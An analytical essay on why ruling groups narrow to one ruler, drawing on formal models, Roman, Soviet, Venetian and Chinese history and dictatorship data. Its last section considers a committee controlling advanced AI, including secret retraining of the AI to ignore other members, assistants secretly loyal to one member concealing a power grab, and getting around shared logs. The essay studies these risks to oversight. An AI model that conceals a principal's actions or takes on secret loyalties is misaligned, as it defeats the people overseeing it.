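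A ruler's steps toward sole power may look harmless to his allies. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of this research, discusses why dictators appoint loyal people to posts that require competence. A minister who hears that the president has replaced the commander of the palace guard cannot easily tell whether the old commander was incompetent or merely independent. The president's allies also cannot fine him or take him to court for a doubtful appointment, so they must either accept it or risk their lives in a rebellion.

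Svolik analysed this conflict as a game between the dictator and the coalition. A simpler calculation shows how it works. Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *W* its value to the allies if it does, *L* its value if it fails, and *S* the value of submitting to a ruler who no longer needs them. They are willing to rebel rather than submit only if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

Suppose success is worth 10 to the allies, failure 0 and submission 4. They will fight only if their chance of success is above 40 per cent. If that chance starts at 50 per cent and each of the ruler's steps reduces it by five points, it falls to 35 per cent after three steps. From then on the allies will submit even if they have proof of what he is doing.

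They could have rebelled while they were stronger, but they had a reason to wait. If the ruler shares power honestly, their position might be worth 6, more than the 5 they can expect from a rebellion with even odds. If *q* is the probability that he is taking power from them and that they will end in submission, which is worth 4, then doing nothing is worth 6(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or 6 − 2*q*. They should therefore rebel only if they think it more likely than not that he is cheating.

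Whether the allies conclude that their leader is seizing power depends partly on how much they trusted him before. Suppose a real power grab produces a suspicious sign 30 per cent of the time, and an innocent reshuffle does so 10 per cent of the time. Allies who already thought a power grab was 50 per cent likely will raise their estimate to 75 per cent after seeing the sign, and rebel. Those who started at 20 per cent will reach only 43 per cent, and wait. The chance that all three steps of a real power grab pass without a suspicious sign is 34 per cent.

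False alarms also give a ruler a reason to strengthen himself, even if he doesn't want to rule alone. An honest ruler still looks suspicious in one case out of ten, and wary allies may then rebel against him. Bermeo similarly suspected that Correa and Erdoğan were partly defending themselves against early removal.

Svolik distinguishes *contested* dictatorships from *established* ones. In a contested dictatorship, the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him. The dictatorship becomes established once he has so much power that rebelling is no longer worth the risk to them. Svolik uses this distinction to explain why some dictators last much longer than others, and why power becomes more concentrated under some of them over time. A ruler who survives the contested period, when he is in most danger, may stay in power for decades.

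The record of how dictators fall is consistent with this. Insiders remove them more often than anyone else does, and coups are also the most common way for a whole authoritarian regime to collapse, accounting for about 35 per cent of collapses since 1945. These figures confirm that allies are dangerous, but they don't show that rulers become safe by accumulating power in small steps, because long-lasting rulers may have been more capable, or luckier in their allies, from the beginning.

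Many dictators govern with a politburo, a ruling council or a party committee. The argument also suggests that such a body could keep a dictatorship contested if it meets regularly and sees the budget and the appointments, because its members can then compare what they know before the ruler has gone too far. But this helps only while they are still strong enough to act on what they learn.

The allies also have to act together. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why some ruling coalitions could resist a dictator's power grabs but fail to do so. An officer who approaches a colleague about a coup may be talking to an informer. The calculation above treats the allies as a single decision-maker, so it probably makes resistance look easier than it is. It also omits the public, although Egorov and Sonin count mass protests and revolutions among the main threats to dictators.

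### The iron law and the narrow corridor

Both of these models begin with a small group already in power. An older argument explains why such a group forms. Robert Michels, a sociologist who wrote mainly about political parties, claimed in 1911 that any large organisation ends up under the control of a few people. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. He argued that a large membership cannot coordinate itself, so it sets up a hierarchy of officials, who then accumulate power and resources.

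Scholars still disagree about whether the law holds and under what conditions. Bocconi University's *Bending the Iron Law* describes a model by Giovanna Invernizzi and Carlo Prato in which party factions can gain by sharing power. A faction with no prospect of influence has little reason to campaign, and the whole party may lose the election as a result. In the model, sharing is more likely when elections are close to winner-takes-all, when the party is small, and when the party can see which faction did the work. Under these conditions, leaders need other people's effort against an outside opponent. A faction that has already defeated every outside opponent would have less reason to share.

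The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a more hopeful account of competition for power in their work on the *narrow corridor*. In it, the state and its elites compete with civil society. When the two sides are closely matched, each has to become stronger to keep up with the other, so neither dominates. For example, a capable tax office leads citizens to organise, and organised citizens force the state to become more capable. If one side is far ahead, the other gives up and the result is dictatorship. The corridor is the range of starting positions from which the two sides stay in balance.

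### A contest with many players

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, extended this kind of competition from two players to any number. The players may be individuals, families or interest groups. Each has a stock of power, *x*, between zero and some maximum. They compete for a prize such as public money or a favourable law, and player *i* wins with probability

*H*ᵢ = exp(λ*x*ᵢ) / [exp(λ*x*₁) + exp(λ*x*₂) + … + exp(λ*x*ₙ)]

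Here *n* is the number of players and λ measures how much power affects the outcome. Every player has the same chance of winning if λ is zero, and the strongest almost always wins if λ is very large. Only differences in power matter, so giving every player the same amount of extra power changes nobody's chances.

The benefit of a little more power is the amount by which it raises the chance of winning. For a prize worth 1, it comes to

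λ × *H*ᵢ × (1 − *H*ᵢ)

This is largest when *H*ᵢ is one half, meaning a player has even odds against all the others combined. A player who is almost certain to win or almost certain to lose gains little from more power.

Power also decays without upkeep, as weapons rust and political friends retire. Building it quickly takes more resources per unit than building it slowly, so no player can leap far ahead at once. Let *c* be the marginal cost of replacing the power that decays. A player whose benefit from more power exceeds *c* will grow stronger or stay at the maximum, and a player whose benefit is below *c* will let power decay.

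Papazyan describes two effects. Under the *Red Queen effect*, closely matched rivals push one another to accumulate power without any of them getting ahead. Under the *discouragement effect*, rivals who are far apart in power have less reason to compete, and those who have fallen behind may give up.

Both can be seen with three players if λ is 4, *c* is 0.5 and the maximum power is 1:

| Starting powers | Benefit of a little more power | Where this leads |
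|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.89 for each | All three stay strong |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.00 for the two leaders, 0.24 for the third | Two oligarchs |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 for the leader, 0.38 for the others | One dictator |

Papazyan explains oligarchy as the combination of two effects. When two players lead, the Red Queen effect keeps them racing against each other, while the discouragement effect removes the third player. This can happen without any agreement between the oligarchs, who may be bitter enemies.

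Once the other two have given up, the dictator in the last line has little to fear, and he lets his power fall from full strength to about 0.61, where its benefit again equals its cost. He stays stronger if he has more subjects, because each powerless person still has a tiny chance of winning and those chances add up. With ten subjects instead of two, he would keep his power at the maximum.

### Why equality may fail in a large society

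Papazyan proves that only four arrangements of power can withstand a small disturbance: all players have the maximum, all have none, a few oligarchs have the maximum and the rest have none, or one dictator has power and nobody else does. If two players have different intermediate amounts, at least one's amount must change. In a large group, the stronger player has more to gain from extra power, so the gap between them widens.

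Equality among powerful players lasts only if

λ(*n* − 1)/*n*² > *c*

In the example, the left-hand side is 1.00 for two players, 0.56 for six and 0.49 for seven. With *c* at 0.5, six equals can stay strong but seven cannot. Each of the seven has only a one-in-seven chance of winning, and a little more power makes too small a difference against six strong rivals to justify maintaining it. Competition therefore sustains equality between a few players, but discourages them from maintaining their power as their number grows. The corridor of starting positions that lead to equality narrows until it disappears.

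Papazyan presents this as an economic basis for Michels' iron law, although Michels' mechanism relied on the need for officials and Papazyan's players need no hierarchy.

A similar limit applies to oligarchies. If the maximum is very high, the powerless hardly affect the oligarchs' chances, so the oligarchs face the same calculation as members of an equal society of the same size. In the example, there could be at most six oligarchs. The formula in Papazyan's December 2025 draft would allow fifteen, but it appears to contain an algebra error. With fifteen oligarchs, the benefit of more power would be about 0.25, only half the upkeep.

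Dictatorship survives in a society of any size if *c* is not too high and one person can hold unlimited power. With power capped at 1, the dictator in the example could withstand about 318 powerless subjects. With more subjects, their combined chances would be so large that he too would find upkeep not worthwhile.

Making power more decisive would stabilise a group of equals but discourage the weaker members of an unequal group from catching up. If λ doubles to 8, up to fourteen equals can stay strong instead of six, because falling slightly behind puts a player at a much greater disadvantage. But for the two weaker players in the last line of the table, the benefit of more power drops from 0.38 to 0.14.

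### How far to trust the large-society result

Papazyan concludes that the present concentration of power in many countries is not an anomaly and will not correct itself, but this claim is stronger than the model supports. The study is a working paper that Papazyan was due to present at a conference in July 2026, and it does not fit the model to data from any country.

The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. In the main version it stays the same however many people compete for it, so a larger population means less for each. An appendix lets the prize grow with the population, and there equality can survive if the growth is fast enough. It need not be especially fast. If the prize grows in proportion to the population, with *r* for each person, the condition for equality becomes

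*r*λ(*n* − 1)/*n* > *c*

The left-hand side now rises with *n* instead of falling towards zero. Two players who compete for a prize of 1 have 0.5 each, and if that amount per person stays constant as players are added, equality holds at every size in this example. Papazyan treats constant resources per head as roughly what economists expect when a population grows. The iron law would then apply more clearly to contests for something fixed, such as a single presidency or one country's oil, than to contests for a share of a whole economy.

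Under Papazyan's own conditions, large societies can also sustain an equal outcome in which nobody accumulates power. When many people compete, even a small first investment in power may not be worthwhile for any of them. If the marginal cost of that investment is 0.4 in the example, nobody makes it once there are nine or more players. Such a society is safe from small disturbances, but not from large ones, such as someone arriving with a private army.

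The number of players in a real country is hard to determine. The United States might count as two parties, a few dozen organised interests or more than 300 million citizens, and the model's prediction differs for each. The model's players cannot form coalitions, which is how weak people usually resist a strong one. They also live briefly and care about the next contest. Papazyan notes that if they were very patient, equality at full strength would be the only stable outcome, because the lasting benefit of power would outweigh the temporary sacrifice of building it.

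Papazyan calls competition "unchecked" when nobody outside the game intervenes. A constitution that limits campaign spending might change the result, but anyone strong enough to impose it would also be a player. Papazyan acknowledges that this problem is unsolved.

### When the models lead to one ruler

The models disagree about Tullock's last step partly because each leaves a different thing free to change.

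| Model | One ruler if | Several remain if | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | One member has more than half of the power | Every smaller winning group would itself break up | How power is divided within the group |
| Svolik | The ruler survives until rebellion is no longer worth the risk | Allies detect his steps while they can still remove him | How visible the steps are, and the odds of a successful coup |
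| Papazyan | One player begins far ahead | A few begin close together and ahead of the rest | The gaps at the start and the number of contenders |

Svolik's model gives the strongest reason to expect one ruler, because a dictator needs to gain unchecked power only once, while the model by Acemoglu and colleagues gives the strongest reason to expect a lasting group. Papazyan's model allows either outcome, and two evenly matched oligarchs can indefinitely prevent each other from taking sole power.

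Combining the first two models makes the trio of police chief, admiral and general look less secure. Suppose the general, who has 5 units, gains half a unit at a time. After five steps he has 7.5, more than half of the new total of 14.5. The admiral foresees this and wants to stop him, but needs the police chief's help. The same fear that stopped the members from purging one another stops the police chief from joining him. If they defeated the general, the admiral would be the stronger of the two and could expel the police chief, who therefore loses his place whichever side wins and has no reason to help.

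Repeated shocks also make a single ruler more likely. Commanders die, regiments change sides, and allies gain or lose strength. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, such changes can shrink the ruling group but cannot enlarge it, because anyone removed never returns. If the changes are frequent enough, one person will eventually hold more than half of the power. Tullock could therefore be right in the long run even though a trio is stable at any given moment. How long this would take depends on how much each person's power fluctuates, and the ruler may die first, in which case the struggle would start again.

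The models also differ in how much planning sole rule requires. Svolik's ruler deliberately takes power from his allies. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, players plan each purge, but the person who ends up ruling alone may have wanted only a larger share. In Papazyan's model, each player keeps or gives up a position depending on how burdensome it is to hold, and one of them may end up as dictator without anyone having intended it.

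## When factions ended in one ruler and when they did not

### Rome, 43 to 30 BC

The Roman Republic had lost its main checks before the struggle that made Octavian, later called Augustus, its sole ruler. Soldiers depended on their commanders for pay and land, so they followed their commanders even against the government. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, and Julius Caesar led his army into Italy in 49 BC. A group of senators killed Caesar in March 44 BC to restore the old constitution, but the Senate still did not control the armies. Octavian, Caesar's eighteen-year-old heir, raised a private force from Caesar's veterans. In August 43 BC he marched on Rome and obtained the consulship, the highest regular office.

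In November 43 BC Octavian made a pact with Mark Antony and Lepidus, two of Caesar's generals. A law gave the three men power for five years to legislate and choose officials. They published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and sold the victims' property to pay their troops. In 42 BC Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius, who had led the plot against Caesar. After that, little could restrain the three men except one another's armies.

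Their alliance broke up in stages. Antony's brother fought Octavian in Italy and lost. When Antony's governor in Gaul died in 40 BC, the governor's son surrendered eleven legions to Octavian. Antony and Octavian came close to war, but their soldiers refused to fight one another, so the two men divided the empire. Antony took the east and Octavian the west, while Lepidus kept Africa.

In 36 BC Octavian's fleet defeated Sextus Pompey, an independent commander who held Sicily. Lepidus had landed there with his own army and claimed the island, but Octavian went into his camp and won over the troops. Lepidus spent the rest of his life in guarded retirement. Also in 36 BC, Antony lost much of his army in a failed campaign against Parthia, in what is now Iran. Octavian defeated him at sea at Actium in 31 BC, and Antony killed himself in Egypt a year later.

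Octavian won with legions, many of which he took from rivals, a gain that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues leaves out. He seems to have wanted first place from the beginning. In November 44 BC Cicero complained in a letter that Octavian had sworn in public by his hope of winning the honours of his adoptive father, Caesar, which had included a dictatorship for life. But Octavian could not have planned the governor's death, Lepidus' blunder or Antony's defeat in the east. He took his chances as they came, and became sole ruler thirteen years after the pact.

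### The Soviet leadership, 1922 to 1929

The Bolsheviks had removed most outside checks on their power by 1922. They dispersed an elected assembly in January 1918, after one sitting, and then suppressed the other parties. In 1921 they banned organised factions inside the Communist Party. The party's leaders could still restrain one another through votes in the Politburo, the small committee that decided policy, and in the larger Central Committee, which elected the Politburo.

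Joseph Stalin became general secretary in April 1922, with Lenin's support. The post looked administrative, but his office assigned officials to party jobs in the provinces. Those officials strongly influenced who went to party congresses. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the general secretary. Stalin could therefore appoint people who would later help decide whether he kept his job. The political scientist Julian Waller says in Statecraft's *How to Build an Authoritarian Regime* that the head of such a party controls its membership, and through it nearly every political decision.

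Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922. In January 1923 he advised the party to remove Stalin as general secretary, and a year later he died. Zinoviev and Kamenev, two other members of the Politburo, nevertheless helped Stalin keep the post because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army. The three isolated Trotsky, and he lost his command in January 1925.

Stalin then sided with Nikolai Bukharin, who favoured concessions to the peasants, against Zinoviev and Kamenev, who lost by 559 votes to 65 at the congress that December. They allied with Trotsky too late, and the party expelled all three men at the end of 1927. Within months Stalin turned against Bukharin over seizing grain from peasants, and Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

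Zinoviev and Kamenev joined a purge that left them exposed to the next one, which the formal model predicts a far-sighted member will refuse to do. They had Lenin's written warning, but they seem to have judged strength by fame and troops instead of control over appointments.

Historians disagree about when Stalin began to aim at sole rule. He offered to resign several times in the 1920s, and he took up rapid industrialisation only after defeating its advocates. The offers may have been tactical, since by then he could expect the Central Committee to refuse them. Either way, the outside checks had failed before he had any known plan to rule alone.

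The process took more than seven years, and even then it was incomplete, since Politburo colleagues still argued with Stalin in the early 1930s. By Nikita Khrushchev's later count, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee at the 1934 congress.

### Venice's limits on the doge

In Venice, leading families shared power for more than five centuries under an elected head of state, the doge, who served for life. Early doges often tried to pass the office to their sons, and several died violently. From the twelfth century the families limited the doge's power. Each new doge swore an oath that listed what he could not do, and a committee revised the list before every election. He could not leave the city without permission or open official letters from abroad unless others were present. In later centuries officials also examined a doge's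 conduct after his death and could fine his heirs.

From 1268 the Great Council, the assembly of the ruling families, chose the doge by alternating lots and votes. It drew thirty members by lot, and a second draw reduced them to nine. The nine elected forty, and another draw reduced the forty to twelve. The process continued in this way until a ninth group, of 41 men, elected the doge. Because of the draws, a faction could not know in advance whose votes to buy.

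Doge Marino Faliero tested these limits in 1355, when he plotted to make himself prince. The plot leaked, and within days the Council of Ten, a committee for state security, had tried and beheaded him. The Ten were dangerous themselves, but each member served for only a year and could not serve again immediately, and no family could have two members at once. The doge presided over the state's councils but did not choose their members, so he lacked the power over appointments that Stalin used. He also had no army of his own, unlike Octavian.

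Venice still concentrated power in a small part of its population. From 1297 the Great Council increasingly admitted only men from established families, who kept control until Napoleon threatened the city in 1797. Venice was also unusual. Milan, Verona, Ferrara and Padua had been self-governing cities with elected officials, but by 1350 each had a lord. Anyone who studied Venice alone would overestimate how reliably such rules work.

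### The Soviet leadership after 1953

When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors had spent years watching him destroy their colleagues. They most feared Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the police and the security troops. In June, Khrushchev and others, including the premier, Georgy Malenkov, had army officers arrest him at a meeting of the leadership. A secret court condemned him, and an officer shot him in December.

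Khrushchev became head of the party and used appointments much as Stalin had. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to dismiss him. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do so. Its members flew to Moscow on military aircraft and kept him in office. The losers survived. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov went to manage a power station. By 1958 Khrushchev headed both the party and the government, and he looked likely to become sole ruler, as Stalin had.

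In October 1964, colleagues whom Khrushchev had promoted removed him from power. He had threatened officials' careers, first by requiring regular turnover on party committees and then by splitting the party's local organisations in two. The head of the KGB, the security police, supported the plotters. Khrushchev retired on a pension, and the Central Committee decided that one person should not again head both the party and the government. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, let officials keep their posts.

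A leader's power of appointment may therefore fail to protect him if his appointees come to fear for their jobs and he cannot rely on the police. The mild treatment of the losers in 1957 probably helped the plotters too, because they had less to lose if they failed. In the earlier calculation about rebellion, raising the value of a failed attempt from 0 to 2 lowers the chance of success that the allies need from 40 to 25 per cent.

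### China from Deng to Xi

*Power Concentration* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) rates how much power each dictator held each year relative to the rest of the elite. By its ratings, China's Communist leaders shared power in 1949. Mao Zedong gained some power in the 1950s, lost it after the famine that followed his Great Leap Forward, and gained far more during the Cultural Revolution.

After Mao died in 1976, leaders who had suffered under him tried to prevent a repetition of his rule. Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful of them from 1978. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, but the more important posts, at the head of the party and the army, had no such limit. By custom, though, leaders came to retire at about 68 and to divide policy areas among the members of the Politburo's Standing Committee.

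Deng's own rule was less collective than these arrangements suggest. He never formally headed the party, yet he and other elders forced out two party leaders, in 1987 and 1989. The customs worked better after he was gone, and the party changed its leader peacefully in 2002 and 2012.

Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012 and soon began a campaign against corruption. In 2015 a court jailed Zhou Yongkang for life, although former members of the Standing Committee like him had until then seemed safe from prosecution. The party named no successor to Xi in 2017. In March 2018 the legislature voted by 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. The presidency carries little power, so the vote mattered mainly because it showed that nobody could make Xi leave. He began a third term as party leader in 2022 with his allies filling the Standing Committee. Even his allies may not be secure,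 since in 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, whom Xi had promoted to the top military command three years earlier.

*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) cites China under Xi as a collegial regime that has moved towards personal rule. Outsiders see little of the bargaining among its leaders, so they cannot be sure how much Xi's colleagues still restrain him. But the order of events differed from Rome's, because the customs of shared rule were working when Xi took office and he then dismantled them from the top. Those customs depended on people whom the leader could investigate or replace, unlike in Venice, where a committee could punish a doge.

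### Personal rule across many countries

The ratings that Geddes and her co-authors use come from their book *How Dictatorships Work*, which covers about 200 dictatorships after the Second World War. For each year from 1946 to 2010, the researchers recorded eight signs of personal power. Four concern the armed forces and police: whether the leader

- personally controls the security police,
- has created a loyal paramilitary force,
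- promotes officers for loyalty,
- jails or kills officers without a fair trial.

The other four are whether he controls appointments to high office, has created a new ruling party, chooses the members of the party's executive committee, and has reduced that committee to approving his decisions. A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

On average, dictatorships begin with shared power and then become more personal. The first leader of a regime gains almost 0.15 points of personal power in his first three years, and later leaders gain less than half as much. Stalin and Xi, who were not the first leaders of their regimes, were therefore unusual. Of the 312 leaders who lasted more than three years, 28 per cent made large gains in their first three. These leaders tended to gain more over the next seven years, and those who had gained nothing early did not catch up.

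Geddes and colleagues think the outcome depends on how united the group was before it took power. A ruler can bargain with rival factions one at a time and give a fallen member's property or posts to the others. A disciplined army or party can bargain as a unit and credibly threaten to remove him. The junior officers who took power in Benin in 1972 invited Major Mathieu Kérékou to lead them. Within three years he had excluded them from the government, jailed several and apparently killed one. The Bolsheviks fit this explanation less well, because their party was exceptionally disciplined, yet once its leaders quarrelled, that discipline helped Stalin, who controlled its appointments.

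In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the same data to follow 466 dictators step by step. Ninety-three of them, or 20 per cent, never took any of the eight steps. Brezhnev ruled longest of these, for 18 years. Apart from him and one other, they lasted 2.7 years on average, so many may have lost power before they could take a step. Most of those who took a step began by appointing loyal people, usually in their first year. Few began with purges alone. Of the 287 dictators whose first moves against the military they tabulated, 196 made no further move of that kind.

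A ruler who gathers power may be trying mainly to survive. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A sole ruler therefore has a strong reason to keep power, whatever he wanted at first.

### How common the narrowing is

The most often quoted figure is the share of dictatorships that are personalist, which rose from 23 per cent in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. It covers the regimes in existence in a given year, so it is not the share of ruling groups that shrank to one person. Many dominant-party and military regimes disappeared around the end of the Cold War. If 23 of 100 dictatorships were personalist and 42 of the others became democracies, the personalist share would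 rise to about 40 per cent without any ruler gaining power.

Whether factions ended in one ruler also depends on how personal rule is measured. *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), compared six measures of personal rule and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, mostly around 0.2. The measures differ even on Mao, and although all six classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, they give different start and end dates for his personal rule. The paper's own definition includes power held by a small elite, so a regime it counts as personalist need not have a single unchecked ruler.

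These data suggest that power in dictatorships often narrows towards one person, but that complete sole rule is less common. About four dictators in five take at least one step towards personal power, but many stop after the first. Just over a quarter of those who last more than three years make large early gains. The data cover all kinds of dictatorship, including some that began with one strong man, so the rate for groups of near-equals could be lower.

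Rulers also took different lengths of time to consolidate power. Power usually shifts fastest in the first three years, which is about how long Kérékou needed. Xi took a little over five years to remove the term limit, Stalin took more than seven to defeat his main rivals, and Octavian took thirteen. Rivals in the slower cases had time to resist, but they mostly used it to fight one another.

Picking cases by their outcome makes the narrowing to one ruler look more certain than it is. Rome and Stalin's Russia are famous partly because one man won. Even a list of rulers in office on a given day is biased in the same direction, because strong rulers stay longer. Among first dictators who survived at least three years, Geddes and colleagues found that those with high early scores ruled for 14.7 years on average and those with low scores for 7.8. If equal numbers of each took office every year,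 the high scorers would make up about 65 per cent of the list. A better test would start with every ruling group that had escaped outside checks and follow each one forward, including those that lost power within a year or two.

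## Whether a group that controls advanced AI would narrow to one person

Octavian became sole ruler by overcoming rivals who had legions to defend them, and Stalin by overcoming rivals who had votes in the Central Committee. If a few people who had escaped every outside check jointly controlled the strongest AI, they would have different defences against one another. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, the group could copy them, and whoever trained them would help decide whom they obeyed.

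No such group has existed, so the only detailed descriptions of one are fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the US President uses emergency powers to sell most of the computing power of five trailing AI companies to the leading one, the fictional OpenBrain. An Oversight Committee then controls OpenBrain's AI. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

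All members must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. A formal order from the committee takes priority over an order from one leader, and the AI must not help anyone change the goals of future systems without approval. Every member can read the logs of everyone's exchanges with the AI.

Some members daydream about taking over the world, but they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. In 2028 the members disagree about who should be the next president. They give both major parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press.

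The committee survives to the end of the story, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that this could not last. The committee would have to give up its power or end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members, and the main struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of public view. The members are also still somewhat constrained from outside, because they expect Congress, the courts and the public to object if they fix the election. The committee's survival is therefore weak evidence of what a group without such checks would do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later published a scenario in which a company head takes over, and a reader asked in a comment what would happen if a power struggle broke out inside such a committee.

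### What a ruler would still need allies for

A dictator's allies need some assurance that he will not turn on them. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) argues that courts and legislatures cannot easily provide it, because they serve whoever appoints their members. The dictator can make a more believable promise by letting a political party control appointments. His allies can then expect a share of offices for years to come, so they have more reason to invest in the party than in a conspiracy.

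This bargain works only if the ruler needs people to fill offices. If AI systems can do the work of ministers and generals, a promise of future posts is worth less, and he loses less by breaking it. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a dictator could use AI to replace even the loyalists who helped him into power.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how rebellions would change if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Some past rebellions succeeded because a regime's essential supporters, such as the army, started them or let them happen. A regime that replaced those supporters with loyal AI would no longer face that danger, but members of the ruling group could still attack one another.

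Members of a group that controls advanced AI might have more reason to fear an attack from one another, because automation would let any of them govern alone. Unlike the soldiers who seized power in Ghana in 1981, a committee member who captured the AI would not need other people to run the country.

The other members' consent would then matter only if the AI required it. A general could once block an order because his soldiers followed him, whereas a member of the Oversight Committee can block a change because the AI's rules require unanimous approval. If one member secretly retrained the AI to ignore the others, their votes would have no effect, even though the written rules stayed the same.

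AI could also reduce the gains from a purge. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society with advanced AI could be extremely rich, which would make stability more attractive to people who value each extra unit of wealth less than the last. Suppose three rulers split an income of 12 equally, and each can use at most 10. Expelling one raises the others' shares from 4 to 6. If the income is 1,200, each has 400, which is more than they can use, so they gain nothing from a purge. But a ruler might still purge the others to make every decision alone, or because they expected a colleague to strike first.

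### Whether each member has AI of their own

Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. Access makes them potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. Where AI does the state's work, a seat on a committee may not be enough to make someone a potential challenger. They might need computing power that the leader cannot switch off, a copy of the AI that obeys them, or command of some of the automated forces.

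Without any of these, the allies could not credibly threaten to rebel. In the earlier example, they would fight only if their chance of success was above 40 per cent. If the leader alone commanded an army of drones, that chance might be close to zero, and they would submit even if they knew exactly what he was doing.

Separate AI forces would restore the threat, but the balance between them could change quickly. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the police chief, the admiral and the general, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, keep one another in power. Suppose AI lets the general's power grow by 10 per cent a month while the others' power stays the same. After four months he has 7.3 units, more than half of the total, and can expel them both. If all three powers grow at the same rate, the balance does not change.

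AI might also break up the trio even if no member's power is growing faster than the others'. The model assumes that an expelled member's power disappears, but computing power can change hands, and it is easier to divide exactly than an army. The admiral and the general could expel the police chief and split his 3 units so that each ended up with 6, leaving neither able to remove the other. The admiral would need to receive his 2 units at the moment of the expulsion, because otherwise the general would be strong enough to expel him too. Transferable power could therefore reduce a stable group of three to a pair, and even a small later gain by either one would be enough for sole rule.

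Another scenario, developed with the AI Futures Project's team, starts with several nearly equal companies. At the beginning of 2027, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. By October they have merged, partly to catch up with it, much as weaker members unite against the strongest in the coalition model. In November the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the merged company, whose AI looks more trustworthy in tests. A committee of government employees and company leaders then takes charge of the important decisions.

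In this scenario, three rivals become one project in less than a year, but no single person takes control. The events are invented, so they illustrate a possibility without showing that it is likely. The scenario does point to a weakness in the idea that several companies would balance one another indefinitely, because a merger or a government order could end the balance even if no company pulled ahead.

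### Who benefits from better monitoring

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, ask why some dictators accept institutions that may constrain them. They argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils give a dictator's allies information that would otherwise be kept secret. This can help the regime survive as long as the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

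The Oversight Committee's shared logs serve the same purpose as such a council, and AI could make them far more informative. If AI assistants raised the chance that each step of a power grab produces a suspicious sign from the earlier example's 30 per cent to 80 per cent, the chance of missing all three steps would fall from 34 per cent to below 1 per cent.

Monitoring would be less useful if it raised too many false alarms. Suppose the allies think a power grab is 20 per cent likely and will rebel if their estimate rises above 50 per cent. Suppose also that a real power grab would set off the alarm 80 per cent of the time. If innocent decisions set it off 10 per cent of the time, one alarm raises the allies' estimate to 67 per cent and they rebel. If innocent decisions set it off 40 per cent of the time, one alarm raises their estimate to only 33 per cent and they wait.

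People could not read the logs unaided. In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies of the AI think at 75 times human speed by February 2028, so together they do as much thinking as 30 million people. The members would have to rely on AI assistants, and an assistant secretly loyal to one member could conceal what that member was doing. Early in the story, the AI reasons in plain English that people can follow, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide. Its more capable successor reasons in a way people cannot follow directly, so they depend on an older AI to check it.

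The person making a power grab could use monitoring too. He could have AI search his colleagues' messages for signs that they were planning to resist. Shared logs can also help him, even if the rules treat every member equally. In *AI 2027*, they prevent members from secretly asking the AI how to plot against one another, but this also keeps honest members from secretly asking how to stop a colleague who is taking over. If he had found a way around the logs, only he could plan in secret with the AI's help.

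### Pacts that AI enforces

Rivals may fight even when both would prefer a compromise, because neither can trust the other to keep to it after gaining the upper hand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it also keeps the trio together in the coalition model.

Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AI could hold rivals to a compromise. The rivals would together design AI systems whose goal was to uphold the agreement, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The systems could act without the officials and police that a court needs to carry out its rulings. If their training had worked, they also would not take power for themselves, as a human commander in the same position might.

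That condition is demanding, since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable with enough time and investment, and point out that an enforcer need not be much more intelligent than a person. If members later disagreed about what the pact required, they could start several fresh copies of the original AI, present the evidence to each in a different order and compare the answers. They could also reset working copies regularly to keep the enforcer's goals from drifting as it learned.

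The transition to such an enforcer would be dangerous, because a member could break the agreement halfway through. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China gradually replace their AI chips with ones that run only a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. A side that breaks the treaty after replacing 30 per cent of its chips has to fight those new chips as well as everything the other side has.

A simple calculation shows when breaking the agreement would pay. Let *a* be the power of the stronger side, *b* the power of the weaker side and *f* the share of the stronger side's systems that already obey the pact. If the larger force always wins, the stronger side can break the pact and win as long as

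*a*(1 − *f*) > *b* + *af*

which is the same as

*f* < (*a* − *b*) / 2*a*

If the sides are equally strong, neither can win by breaking the pact once they have begun replacing their systems with ones that obey it. But a side with five times the other's power can still win that way until 40 per cent of its own systems have been replaced. A weaker member should therefore insist that the stronger one replace his systems first. The stronger one may refuse, especially if he expects to be able to rule alone soon.

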